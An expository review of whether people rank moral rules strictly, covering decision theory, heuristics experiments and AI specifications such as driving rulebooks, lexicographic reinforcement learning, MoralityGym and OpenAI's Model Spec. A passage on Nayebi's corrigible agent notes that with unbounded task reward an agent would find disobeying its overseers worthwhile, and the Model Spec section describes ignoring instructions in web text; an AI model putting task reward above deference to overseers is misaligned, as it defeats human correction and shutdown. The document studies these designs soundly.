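# How well lexicographic rule ordering describes human moral judgment

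## What a lexicographic ordering is and what it predicts

A lexicographic ordering ranks options by several criteria in a strict order of importance. The first criterion on which two options differ determines which is better, regardless of the later criteria. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" is listed before "babble" because of their first letters, whatever letters follow. In morality, the criteria are rules. Someone who ranks "do not kill" above "do not lie" in this way will tell any number of lies to avoid a killing, and will weigh the lies only when the options involve the same amount of killing. Philosophers often call this structure lexical priority.

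*Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) lists psychology, economics and marketing among the fields that use lexicographic ordering, and repeats an observation that the Talmud contains arguments for ranking reasons this way. Some engineers write the specifications of self-driving cars as rulebooks, which are sets of rules with priorities among them. Ranking is attractive partly because it spares people the difficulty of deciding how much of one good is worth how much of another. Experiments are needed to test whether people judge moral questions by ranking, but they are hard to design because ranking and ordinary weighing give the same answer to many questions.

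### Ranking beside weighing

In a lexicographic ordering, the rules are numbered from 1 to n, most important first, and each option gets a score on each rule, with higher scores for keeping the rule better. An option is then a list of scores, u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a paper on setting goals for AI agents, gives the standard definition, in which u beats v if, for some position k, u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ, regardless of the scores after position k.

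The usual alternative to a lexicographic ordering is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. The option with the larger total is preferred. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that enough of one good can make up for a loss of another. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. With w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, for example, a person wants 100 units of the second good for giving up one unit of the first. A lexicographic ordering has no such exchange rate because it is noncompensatory, meaning that no amount of the lower good makes up for a loss of the higher one.

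The economist Peter Fishburn turned this into a condition on choices, and Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) restate it in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*. It concerns two choices, each between a first and a second option. If the first option wins on the same rules in both choices, and loses on the same rules in both, then the person must choose the same way in both, regardless of the size of the wins and losses.

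Suppose a town has to pick one of three flood plans, and its council cares first about lives saved and second about injuries prevented.

| Plan | Lives saved | Injuries prevented | Total if 1 life = 100 injuries | Total if 1 life = 1,000 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 9 | 500 | 1,400 | 9,500 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 1,020 | 10,020 |

A council that ranks lives strictly above injuries puts C first, A second and B last. C and A tie on lives, so injuries decide between them, and B loses to both because it saves one life fewer. A council that weighs lives against injuries, and counts a life as worth 100 injuries, puts B first. If it counts a life as worth 1,000 injuries, it agrees with the strict ranking on all three plans, and an observer who saw only these choices could not tell which method it uses. To find out, the observer would have to change the plans.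 If B prevented 1,100 injuries instead of 500, its total would rise to 10,100 and the weighing council would switch to it. The strict council would still put B last, however many injuries it prevented.

### Why a single number cannot always stand in for a ranking

Economists often represent a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no such function exists for a lexicographic ordering over continuous quantities. Suppose there were a utility function U for two goods, each of which can come in any real amount. For every amount x of the first good, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between U(x, 0) and U(x, 1). The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because any option with more of the first good beats every option with less. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that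 no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers x than there are fractions, so U cannot exist.

The result holds only for continuous quantities. Lives and injuries come in whole numbers, so a single function can rank the flood plans. One such function is lives saved plus I/(I + 1), where I is the number of injuries prevented. The fraction is always less than 1, so preventing any number of injuries counts for less than saving one life. But if the number of injuries has no upper limit, no weighted sum of lives and injuries can produce the same ranking.

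The lack of a utility function doesn't make strict ranking irrational either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the standard theory of choice under risk from four axioms: a person can compare any two gambles; the comparisons do not run in circles; mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is better; and if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Strict ranking violates the last axiom, called continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a person who keeps the other three axioms but gives up continuity still maximizes expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers, and lists are compared lexicographically. So a person who ranks strictly can be consistent, though this doesn't show that such people are common.

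### When rules are either kept or broken

Many moral rules are either kept or broken, as when a person lies or does not. For such rules, a weighted sum can copy a strict ranking exactly. Take four rules with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. If one option keeps the top rule and the other breaks it, the first gains 8 points, and the other can gain at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 from the remaining rules. If the options tie on the top rule but differ on the second, the one that keeps the second gains 4 points against at most 3, and so on down the list. The sixteen possible patterns of kept and broken rules therefore get totals from 0 to 15, in the same order as under a strict ranking. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, states the general condition, established in earlier work: with yes/no attributes, the two methods always choose alike if each weight exceeds the sum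 of all the weights after it.

Engineers deliberately use steep weights to reproduce a ranking. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, turns a ranking into a score by giving each broken rule a penalty of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so breaking one rule counts for more than breaking all the rules below it. Because steep weights can match a ranking in this way, experimenters and programs that try to learn a person's values from choices face a problem. If each option either keeps or breaks each rule, no number of choices can show that a person ranks the rules rather than weighing them with steep weights.

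Even when weights are flatter, they are hard to distinguish from a ranking. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, considered options with three yes/no attributes, which give eight possible patterns and 28 pairs. In 19 pairs, one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on some, so any sensible method picks it. In eight of the other nine, a ranking picks the same option as any set of weights that decreases from the first attribute to the third. In the remaining pair, one option has only the top attribute and the other has only the two lower ones. A person whose two lower weights together exceed the top weight will choose the second option in that pair, but will look like a strict ranker in the other 27. A survey that picked its moral dilemmas at random would therefore mostly ask questions that cannot distinguish the two models.

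Şimşek measured how often a lexicographic rule agrees with a weighted sum, using 51 real-world datasets on subjects from sport to medicine. The task was to guess which of two objects scores higher on some outcome. Deciding by the first attribute that differed gave the same answer as a fitted weighted sum in 85 percent of pairs in the median dataset, and in 96 percent after Şimşek reduced every attribute to yes or no. Weights steep enough to guarantee agreement were rare (on average, 17 percent of the fitted models for the yes/no data had them), so most of the agreement depended on which pairs were compared. None of these datasets concerned morality, and moral dilemmas are often built to set rules against each other, which should lower the figure. Still, if a lexicographic model predicts 90 percent of someone's choices, that is weak evidence that the person ranks rules unless the model also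 beats a weighted one on the pairs where the two disagree.

Goswami and colleagues point out that a person who cares about only one attribute will often look like a strict ranker. The two differ only when the options tie on the top attribute, because the ranker then compares the options on the second attribute, while the single-minded person is indifferent. Goswami and colleagues also note that some researchers who survey health care preferences delete answers that look lexicographic because their statistical models cannot handle them. A low count of strict rankers in such a study may therefore reflect these deletions more than the respondents' preferences.

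### Saying, choosing and reasoning

"People rank moral rules" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

People may say that they rank moral rules, choose as if they do, or reason by ranking. Most people would presumably say that no sum of money could justify selling a child, which is a statement about a ranking. People choose as if they rank when a lexicographic ordering predicts what they pick. They reason by ranking when they check the top rule, stop if it settles the matter, and otherwise go on to the next one. A judge who adds up reasons with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 chooses as if ranking, because each weight is greater than the sum of the smaller ones, but does not reason that way. A person who sincerely says that nothing could justify a lie may still tell one when the consequences of honesty get worse.

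Take The Best, a rule that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced in the 1990s, is a precise model of lexicographic reasoning. A person who uses it looks through the cues in order of how well they predict the right answer, stops at the first cue that differs between the two options, and chooses by that cue alone. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) sets Take The Best beside two other standard models, tallying and the weighted sum. In tallying, a person counts the cues in favor of each option, weighting each cue equally. A moral ranking follows the same steps as Take The Best but orders considerations by importance instead of accuracy. Testing whether people follow these steps requires evidence beyond their choices, such as what they looked at before deciding or how long they took.

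Lexicographic ordering may also fit more naturally as a claim about how people reason. Goswami and colleagues observe that researchers often treat a lexicographic preference more as a heuristic than as an exact account of what people want. The heuristic is a shortcut for people with little time and many things to compare. People can use a shortcut often and still abandon it when a case is strange enough or the stakes are high enough.

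### Looser kinds of ranking

Strict ranking looks least reasonable when the options differ only slightly on the top-ranked rule. Manzini and Mariotti give the example of a house buyer for whom price matters most. Hardly any such buyer would turn down a much better neighborhood to save a few dollars. Amos Tversky's answer, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), was the lexicographic semiorder, a lexicographic ordering that treats small differences as ties. The person sets a threshold σ and decides by the highest-ranked rule on which the options differ by more than σ.

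The threshold can make preferences run in a circle, which cannot happen with a strict ranking or a weighted sum. Suppose the flood council ignores differences of one life and has three new plans: P saves 10 lives and prevents no injuries, Q saves 9 and prevents 50, and R saves 8 and prevents 100. Q beats P, because one life counts as a tie and Q prevents more injuries. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because two lives is more than the threshold. Tversky reported such circles in choices between gambles, although according to Goswami and colleagues, later experiments give them no conclusive support. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares the semiorder with a compensatory model, in which people add up the differences between two options. That model can also produce circles, so a circle would not prove that someone ranks.

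Manzini and Mariotti proved that any pattern of pairwise choices fits some lexicographic semiorder, as long as the options can be listed one by one, although Tversky had thought the semiorder "likely to be too restrictive in many contexts". Their construction adds a new criterion for every option. In moral psychology, the claim that "people follow some lexicographic semiorder" is therefore empty until someone specifies in advance which rules are on the list and how large the thresholds are.

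Threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule binds until the losses from keeping it pass some level, uses a different kind of threshold. A person might refuse to torture one prisoner to save five or fifty people but agree to do it to save a million. A semiorder's threshold makes a person ignore small differences on the higher rule, while this one lets a very large amount of the lower good override that rule. Below the threshold, threshold deontology predicts the same judgments as a strict ranking, so a study can distinguish the two only if it includes large enough benefits.

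Two further variants change the list of rules. The first is a partial order, in which some rules have no priority over each other. For example, a person may put "do not kill" above both "do not lie" and "do not steal" but have no view on which of those two comes first. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) extends Take The Best in this direction, with decision rules that let several criteria share a rank and that reduce to Take The Best when no two criteria do. In the second variant, the order changes with context. Someone may rank honesty above kindness in a courtroom and kindness above honesty at a deathbed, and apply each ranking strictly. Chang and colleagues design their driving rulebooks so that users can adapt the priorities in this way. The model is still testable if the contexts are few and can be named beforehand, but not if every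 awkward judgment counts as a new context.

### Ranking, moral theory and risk

Moral psychologists often sort judgments into deontological ones, which depend on whether an act keeps or breaks a duty, and consequentialist ones, which depend on how good or bad the results are. Either kind of judgment can come from ranking considerations strictly or from weighing them against each other. Absolute deontologists rank duties above consequences. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) cites Immanuel Kant on keeping promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on never knowingly punishing the innocent, whatever the consequences. Threshold deontologists, however, give duties great weight but let bad enough consequences override them. And John Stuart Mill, a consequentialist, is usually read as holding that intellectual pleasures are better than any quantity of merely bodily ones, which is a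 strict ranking of results. So whether a person would push a man off a bridge to save five others does not yet show whether that person ranks or weighs. A threshold deontologist could refuse to push, and someone who puts "minimize deaths" at the top of a strict list would push.

Any strict ranking is hard to apply when nobody knows for certain whether an act will break the top rule. Huemer sees three possible policies for such cases. One is to avoid every act that has any chance of breaking the rule. Almost every act has some tiny chance of breaking almost any rule (a person may have forgotten an old promise not to do it, for example), so this policy forbids nearly everything, and a court that followed it could never convict anyone. Another is to apply the rule only when the breach is certain, but then it hardly ever applies.

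The remaining policy is to forbid an act only when its chance of breaking the rule exceeds a cut-off, say 5 percent. Suppose two acts each carry an independent 4 percent chance of breaking the rule, and each does a great deal of good. Each act is permissible on its own, but doing both is forbidden because the chance that at least one breaks the rule is about 7.8 percent. Huemer takes this as a reason to doubt lexical priority altogether. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that theories with strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

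For a descriptive question, which policy is right matters less than which one strict ranking implies. In Hausner's version of expected utility, it implies zero tolerance for any risk of the worst outcome. Shakerinava and colleagues state this as an axiom they call Safety First. Suppose an outcome is so bad that it belongs on a level of its own, and neither of two gambles can lead to it. If the first gamble is mixed with a chance ε of that outcome, the mixture is worse than the second gamble for every ε above zero, however attractive the first gamble was. People who behave otherwise may still have a ranking in some sense, but they have added a cut-off to it, and their judgments depend heavily on that cut-off.

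### Five predictions

If people rank moral rules strictly, then the following should hold.

1. People look no further than the first rule that differs. Once it has settled the matter, the remaining facts of the case should have no effect on the judgment, and people who reason by ranking should not even look at them. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, derived a test of this for gambles that carries over to moral cases: two changes that are each too small to reverse a choice should not reverse it together. For someone who adds up reasons, they sometimes will.

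2. People refuse trades between a higher and a lower good. They can name no exchange rate, and they do not reveal one in what they choose.

3. No ratio of benefits changes the verdict. If saving one life beats preventing ten injuries, it also beats preventing ten million. Birnbaum calls this priority dominance. It concerns the lower good only. A person who ranks lives saved above everything should still care whether the number of lives is nine or ten, so complete indifference to numbers, known as quantity insensitivity, fits a strict ranking only where the top rule is of the yes-or-no kind. Threshold deontologists give up this prediction at very high stakes.

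4. Any small probability of breaking the top rule decides. Between two options that are otherwise acceptable, a person should take the one with the lower chance of a breach, even if the difference is one in a billion and the other option is far better in every other way. A lexicographic semiorder drops this prediction for differences below the threshold.

5. The order stays fixed. The rule that comes first in one dilemma comes first in the next, whatever the setting, the wording or the people involved. A model in which the order depends on context gives this up, and then owes an account of which contexts change the order and how.

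## AI specifications that rank rules strictly

Engineers have written strict rankings into self-driving cars, agents that learn by trial and error, and tests of machine ethics. OpenAI uses one to decide which instructions its language models follow. Some of these designs compare options rule by rule, while others approximate a ranking by giving higher-ranked rules much larger weights. The designs also differ in what they rank and in their designers' reasons for using a ranking.

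### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the formalism that the company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. A rulebook compares trajectories, which include the movements of the car and everyone around it. Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance.

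The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If any speeding scored 1, a car already over the limit would have no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues therefore score the time spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. They rule out no trajectory, because sometimes every available one is terrible and the car must still take one. Fixed weights can exactly reproduce a strict ranking of the rules if each rule is simply kept or broken, but not if the scores are graded, as they are here.

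In a rulebook, one rule can rank above another, two rules can share a rank, or their relative priority can be left unspecified. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ that x violates less (r′(x) < r′(y)). When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other rule, this is the ordinary lexicographic ordering.

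In one example, a car approaching an obstacle has four trajectories to choose from. Not getting blocked ranks highest, and taking a short path ranks lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank in between, with neither given priority over the other.

| Trajectory | Gets blocked | Leaves its lane | Passes too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
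| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Trajectory a ranks below the other three because it gets blocked, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. But b and c are not comparable, because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the only rule ranked above those two. The developers can leave the choice open or add a priority. Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a, and the reverse gives c, d, b, a.

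Rulebooks also allow some weighing, since developers may merge two rules of the same rank into a weighted sum, which sets an exchange rate between them. A rulebook can therefore be compensatory within a rank and noncompensatory between ranks. Censi and colleagues prove that merging rules this way never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had, and neither does adding a priority or putting a new rule at the bottom. A company could thus start from an international rulebook and add local rules for each country. The guarantee does not cover inserting a new rule higher up.

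In one example, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, where it would be at fault. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If nothing else ranked higher, the same two rules would make the car choose a deadly crash caused by another driver over a scratch that was its own fault. A designer can prevent this by ranking the avoidance of harm to people highest, but then has to check every other pair of neighboring rules for the same problem.

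### Learning one objective at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation. There is usually one kind of reward, but in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the agent several, ranked by priority, such as safety first and speed second.

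The definition narrows the set of all possible policies one reward at a time. The first step keeps the policies whose expected total of the first reward is within ε₁ of the best achievable. The second keeps those policies that are also within ε₂ of the best the remaining policies can achieve on the second reward, and so on down the list. If safety ranks first and speed second, speed only decides among policies that are already about as safe as possible. The tolerances are the slack, and setting them all to zero gives a strict lexicographic ordering.

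One family of their algorithms applies the same idea to single actions. The agent estimates each action's long-run value on each objective, discards every action more than τ below the best on the first objective, then repeats the step on the remaining actions with the second. This tolerance is needed because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. Without it, noise in the safety estimates would decide nearly every choice, and speed would rarely matter. If τ is smaller than the smallest real gap between the values of two actions, the agent still learns an exactly lexicographic policy, but the designer usually cannot know that gap beforehand.

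Larger slack allows a larger loss on the top objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the slack and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 1, a hundred times the slack, because small losses add up over many steps. Without further knowledge of the environment, their guarantee covers only the top two objectives.

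Between two actions, the slack works like the threshold in Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, and it causes some of the same oddities. For example, removing an option that an agent would not have chosen can change its choice. In the flood plans P, Q and R that produced a circle, each plan saves one life fewer than the one before but prevents 50 more injuries. With a slack of one life, an agent choosing among all three rejects R for saving too few lives, then picks Q because it prevents more injuries than P. If P is removed, R is within one life of Q, which saves the most lives of the remaining plans, so the agent picks R for preventing more injuries.

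A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It treats performance on each higher objective as a constraint with its own multiplier. If safety is one of these objectives and falls too far below the level already reached, its multiplier rises and the next updates favor safety more. Each update improves a weighted sum of the objectives, but the algorithm finds the weights during training.

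Experiments by Skalse and colleagues show what can happen to the lower-ranked objective. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes knocked it off course a tenth of the time. One lexicographic algorithm was the safest tested but earned no reward for reaching the goal. Two others were about as safe as the better rival methods and earned the most reward of the constrained agents. In another test, agents steered a car through dense traffic at an intersection. No algorithm learned to crash noticeably less than an agent acting at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination, which Skalse and colleagues call failing gracefully. For a real car, one might prefer an agent that gave up the trip when it could not make it safe.

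### Steep weights in place of a ranking

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces 98 small simulated worlds to test how well learning agents respect a ranking of moral norms. The worlds are based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone intervenes in a way that harms others. Each norm requires or prohibits something and has a "force", a unique whole number that sets its place in a strict order. An agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps each norm.

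The overall score is a weighted average whose weights rise steeply. The lowest norm has weight 1, and each higher norm's weight is 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, all divided by a small number β. With β = 0.01, the lowest two norms have weights of 1 and 200, and a third would have 20,200. A difference of 0.01 on one norm therefore outweighs all the lower norms combined. A lower norm can still outweigh differences smaller than 0.005, so the score only approximates a lexicographic ordering.

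In one scenario the agent can do nothing and let five people die, flip a switch so that three die, or push one person onto the track. The formula gives these scores under the two possible orders of "do no personal harm" and "minimize deaths":

| Action | Deaths | Score with personal harm first | Score with deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
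| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Rosen and colleagues score agents against four different orderings of norms, some of which put personal harm first and some total harm, and do not argue that any of them is the correct one. When personal harm comes first, saving two lives by flipping the switch raises the score by only 0.002, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent handles anything below the top norm. In one scenario that allowed pushing, switching and self-sacrifice, an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, while a standard learning algorithm trained only to finish its task scored 0.192. In every scenario they report, the best agent was one whose reward included penalties for breaking norms, weighted by priority.

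*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses steep weights for a different purpose. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives it five goals, in this order: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do the task. In the basic model, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off.

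The total is a weighted sum with weights α₁ to α₅, and the weights have to satisfy certain inequalities. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting at once scores −1, so acting at once costs 2α₁. Truthfulness also runs from −1 to +1, the score for side effects varies by at most 1, and the task reward lies between −B and B. The most an agent could gain on those three goals is therefore 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. Halving both sides gives Nayebi's condition for deference to win:

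α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Finite weights suffice because every goal has a limited range. With an unlimited task reward, some task would always be valuable enough to justify disobedience. The condition is also weaker than a full ranking, since it leaves out α₂, the weight on keeping the off switch working. With B = 1, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy it. Disobeying then lowers the total score by 20 points, but the four lower goals together can change it by up to 27. Such weights make the agent wait in Nayebi's off-switch game, but they do not rank every set of outcomes lexicographically.

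Nayebi also proves that the agent remains mostly safe when it has learned only approximations of the five goals. The chance of a failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors. The constant shrinks as the gaps between weights widen, so designers have a reason to make the gaps larger than the basic condition requires. No method can always determine whether an agent that an attacker may have altered will ever misbehave, but Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

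### The Model Spec and the chain of command

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its language models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places a "chain of command" at the Spec's core. Every policy in the Spec and every instruction to the model has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, that version broke ties within a level by favoring explicit instructions over implicit ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones. Material with no authority, such as text on a web page, ranks below all these levels, and by default the model should ignore instructions in it.

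The hard rules have lexicographic priority over the defaults below them. If a user asks for help making a bomb, no amount of pleading or usefulness is supposed to outweigh the hard rule against it. People can change the defaults. Users can shift tone and style just by how they write, but they have to ask explicitly to change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity.

Other parts of OpenAI's specification list considerations for the model to weigh in gray areas, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". For instance, a model acting on someone's behalf should prefer reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, but balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. The model also has to follow both the spirit and the letter of an instruction, so it needs judgment to work out whether two instructions conflict before it can apply the ranking.

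On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which ask its models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect people's agency and act with care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The chain of command is now in the section on faithfulness to human intent (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz also observes that the values often conflict, which makes the Spec a document about trade-offs. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) said it had introduced the levels of authority because its overall goals were too broad to dictate what to do when they conflict.

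Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. That contrast does not settle whether priorities are strict, because a person of good character may refuse a few acts absolutely and weigh everything else.

### Ranking instructions and ranking values

The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec ranks sources of instructions, not moral values. For example, truthfulness is a user-level default, which means that a user can change it by explicitly asking for a different factual stance. If the levels ranked values, this would imply that a user's wishes matter more than the truth. Similarly, the model will roast a user who asks for it, because the request has more authority than the Spec's default against abuse. Someone who ranked "do not insult people" above "do what people ask" would refuse the same request.

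A single instruction can also involve one kind of ranking without the other. The October revision moved the principle about side effects from the root level to the user level, but the principle still tells the model to weigh several things against each other. A root-level rule could likewise tell a model to balance privacy against safety. The model would follow that rule over any conflicting lower-level instruction, but in applying it would let a gain in one value make up for a loss in the other.

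People make the same distinction at work. A clerk can apply a national statute over a city bylaw without thinking that the statute's subject is morally more important. So experiments on whether people would trade honesty for lives do not test the chain of command. Rulebooks and MoralityGym differ because their rules are about harms and duties themselves.

### Why designers rank

OpenAI's reasons are that users should be able to predict how its models behave, and that outsiders should be able to debate the published rules and use them to tell bugs from intended behavior. It also wants to avoid deciding some moral questions. It argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale.

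Nayebi uses a strict ranking to prove guarantees about an agent's behavior. Training from human feedback usually combines every norm into one learned score, which cannot guarantee that obedience will win when it conflicts with the task. Nayebi's agent also maximizes a single number, but the designer chooses the gaps between the weights, and the proofs depend on those gaps. Nayebi presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality, so the argument would hold even if people do not rank their values.

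Strict ranking appeals to Skalse and colleagues because it leaves designers fewer numbers to choose. Their example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, for which there is in general no straightforward way to write a single reward that never gives the agent an incentive to put a lower-ranked law first. The usual alternative is a fixed limit on how much harm the agent may do, but to set one, the designer has to know how safe the agent can get. A lexicographic agent doesn't need this limit because it can aim to be as safe as possible, though someone still has to choose a number for its slack.

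Censi and colleagues wanted a specification precise enough for a regulator to adopt. They argue that if safety rules rank highest, a car can learn local driving habits from data without becoming less safe, even if someone has tampered with the data. They write that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the priorities. This would bring in the public's moral views indirectly. People who weigh harms against each other may find it hard to agree on any strict order, and whether human raters endorse a given rulebook's choices is an empirical question. The argument about tampered data does not depend on such agreement or endorsement.

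Only Rosen and colleagues justify the ranking itself by how people think. They write that human moral reasoning is "inherently hierarchical", depends on context and responds to competing obligations. They cite research on which moral concerns people have, whom people consider deserving of protection, and how intent, empathy, stress and culture affect judgments of trolley problems. They concede that a strict order cannot represent dilemmas in which two conflicting norms have equal force. A larger problem is that people who weigh norms against each other also have a hierarchy if some norms weigh more than others. To support weights of 200 to 1, the evidence would have to show that people won't violate the higher norm to satisfy the lower one, even when a great deal is at stake under the lower one.

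## Deciding on the first reason that differs: evidence on noncompensatory heuristics

People who rank moral rules strictly should stop at the first rule on which two options differ. Psychologists have studied such procedures, which they call noncompensatory heuristics, since the late 1960s, though mostly in judgments about gambles, companies and cities rather than moral questions. In experiments, some people do decide this way, mainly when information is costly or hard to reach. When information is free and easy to see, most people usually consider more of it than a strict ranking requires.

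### Three ways to decide without weighing

Psychologists divide the take-the-best heuristic into a search rule (start with the most valid cue), a stopping rule (stop at the first cue that differs) and a decision rule (choose the option that this cue favors). If a cue points to the right answer in R pairs and to the wrong one in W pairs, its validity is R/(R + W). Suppose someone is guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If both are state capitals, they move on to the next cue, such as whether the city has a team in the national soccer league. If only one city has a team, they pick that city without checking whether the other has a university.

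Take-the-best became well known because it loses so little accuracy. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein fitted several methods to half of a set of 83 German cities and tested them on the other half. Take-the-best picked the larger city 72.2 percent of the time, against 71.9 percent for multiple regression, which weighs every cue. But Newell and Shanks point out in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* that such simulations don't show how people actually decide.

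In 1972 Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a procedure for choosing among several options. A person picks one aspect, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option remains. More important aspects are more likely to come first. Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that treats malaria abroad and a local library, and cares three times as much about saving lives as about helping neighbors. Three times out of four the donor starts with saving lives and gives to the malaria charity, and otherwise the library gets the money. The donor never trades one good against the other, because a discarded option cannot come back. But the order of reasons changes from one occasion to the next, which a strict ranking does not allow, and over many gifts the donor's choices resemble those of someone who weighs the two goods.

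Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig published the priority heuristic, a model of how people choose between gambles, in 2006. When neither gamble can lose money, a person first compares the smallest possible gains and stops there if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer. Otherwise, the person compares the chances of getting those smallest gains and stops if they differ by at least 10 percentage points. If they don't, the person compares the largest gains. These thresholds make the heuristic a lexicographic semiorder.

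Suppose a person must choose between a 45 percent chance of $6,000 and a 90 percent chance of $3,000, with nothing otherwise. The smallest gain is zero in both gambles, so it can't decide the choice. The person then compares the chances of getting nothing, which are 55 percent in the first gamble and 10 percent in the second. The difference is well over the 10-point threshold, so the person stops there and takes the second gamble, as did 86 percent of the people Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked.

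The size of the larger prize played no part in that decision. If that prize rose from $6,000 to $600,000, the heuristic would still select the 90 percent chance of $3,000, even though the other gamble would be worth $270,000 on average. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore limit the heuristic to hard choices, in which the gambles have similar average payoffs. This is a large concession, because a person has to compare the gambles in some other way to know that the choice is hard.

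### Circular choices

Tversky's 1969 experiment looked for the circles that a lexicographic semiorder can produce. It used five gambles, each showing the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disk:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

Neighboring gambles differ by only about 4 percentage points in the chance of winning. Someone who treats such a small difference as a tie will choose by prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But a and e differ by about 17 points, so the same person will prefer e to a. The priority heuristic, published 37 years later, predicts this cycle.

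Tversky tested 18 students, picked out eight who seemed prone to circular preferences, and had them choose between the options in each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern. But people do not always make the same choice twice, and someone who picks a over b in 12 of 20 trials may have no firm preference. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985 with a stricter statistical test and found reliable circular preferences in only one of the eight. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober ran an updated version with 18 participants. They could explain nearly everyone's choices by supposing that each person moved between several noncircular orderings.

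These results count against semiorders with noticeable thresholds. They leave strict ranking untouched, since it never produces circles.

### How many people take the best

Arndt Bröder tested take-the-best in four experiments, which Newell and Shanks summarize. In the last two, participants played stockbrokers who predicted which of two companies' shares would earn more. Before each prediction they could buy up to four yes-or-no facts about the companies, such as whether each was well established. Bröder classified 65 percent of participants as users of take-the-best when the facts were expensive, and about 15 percent when they were cheap or free.

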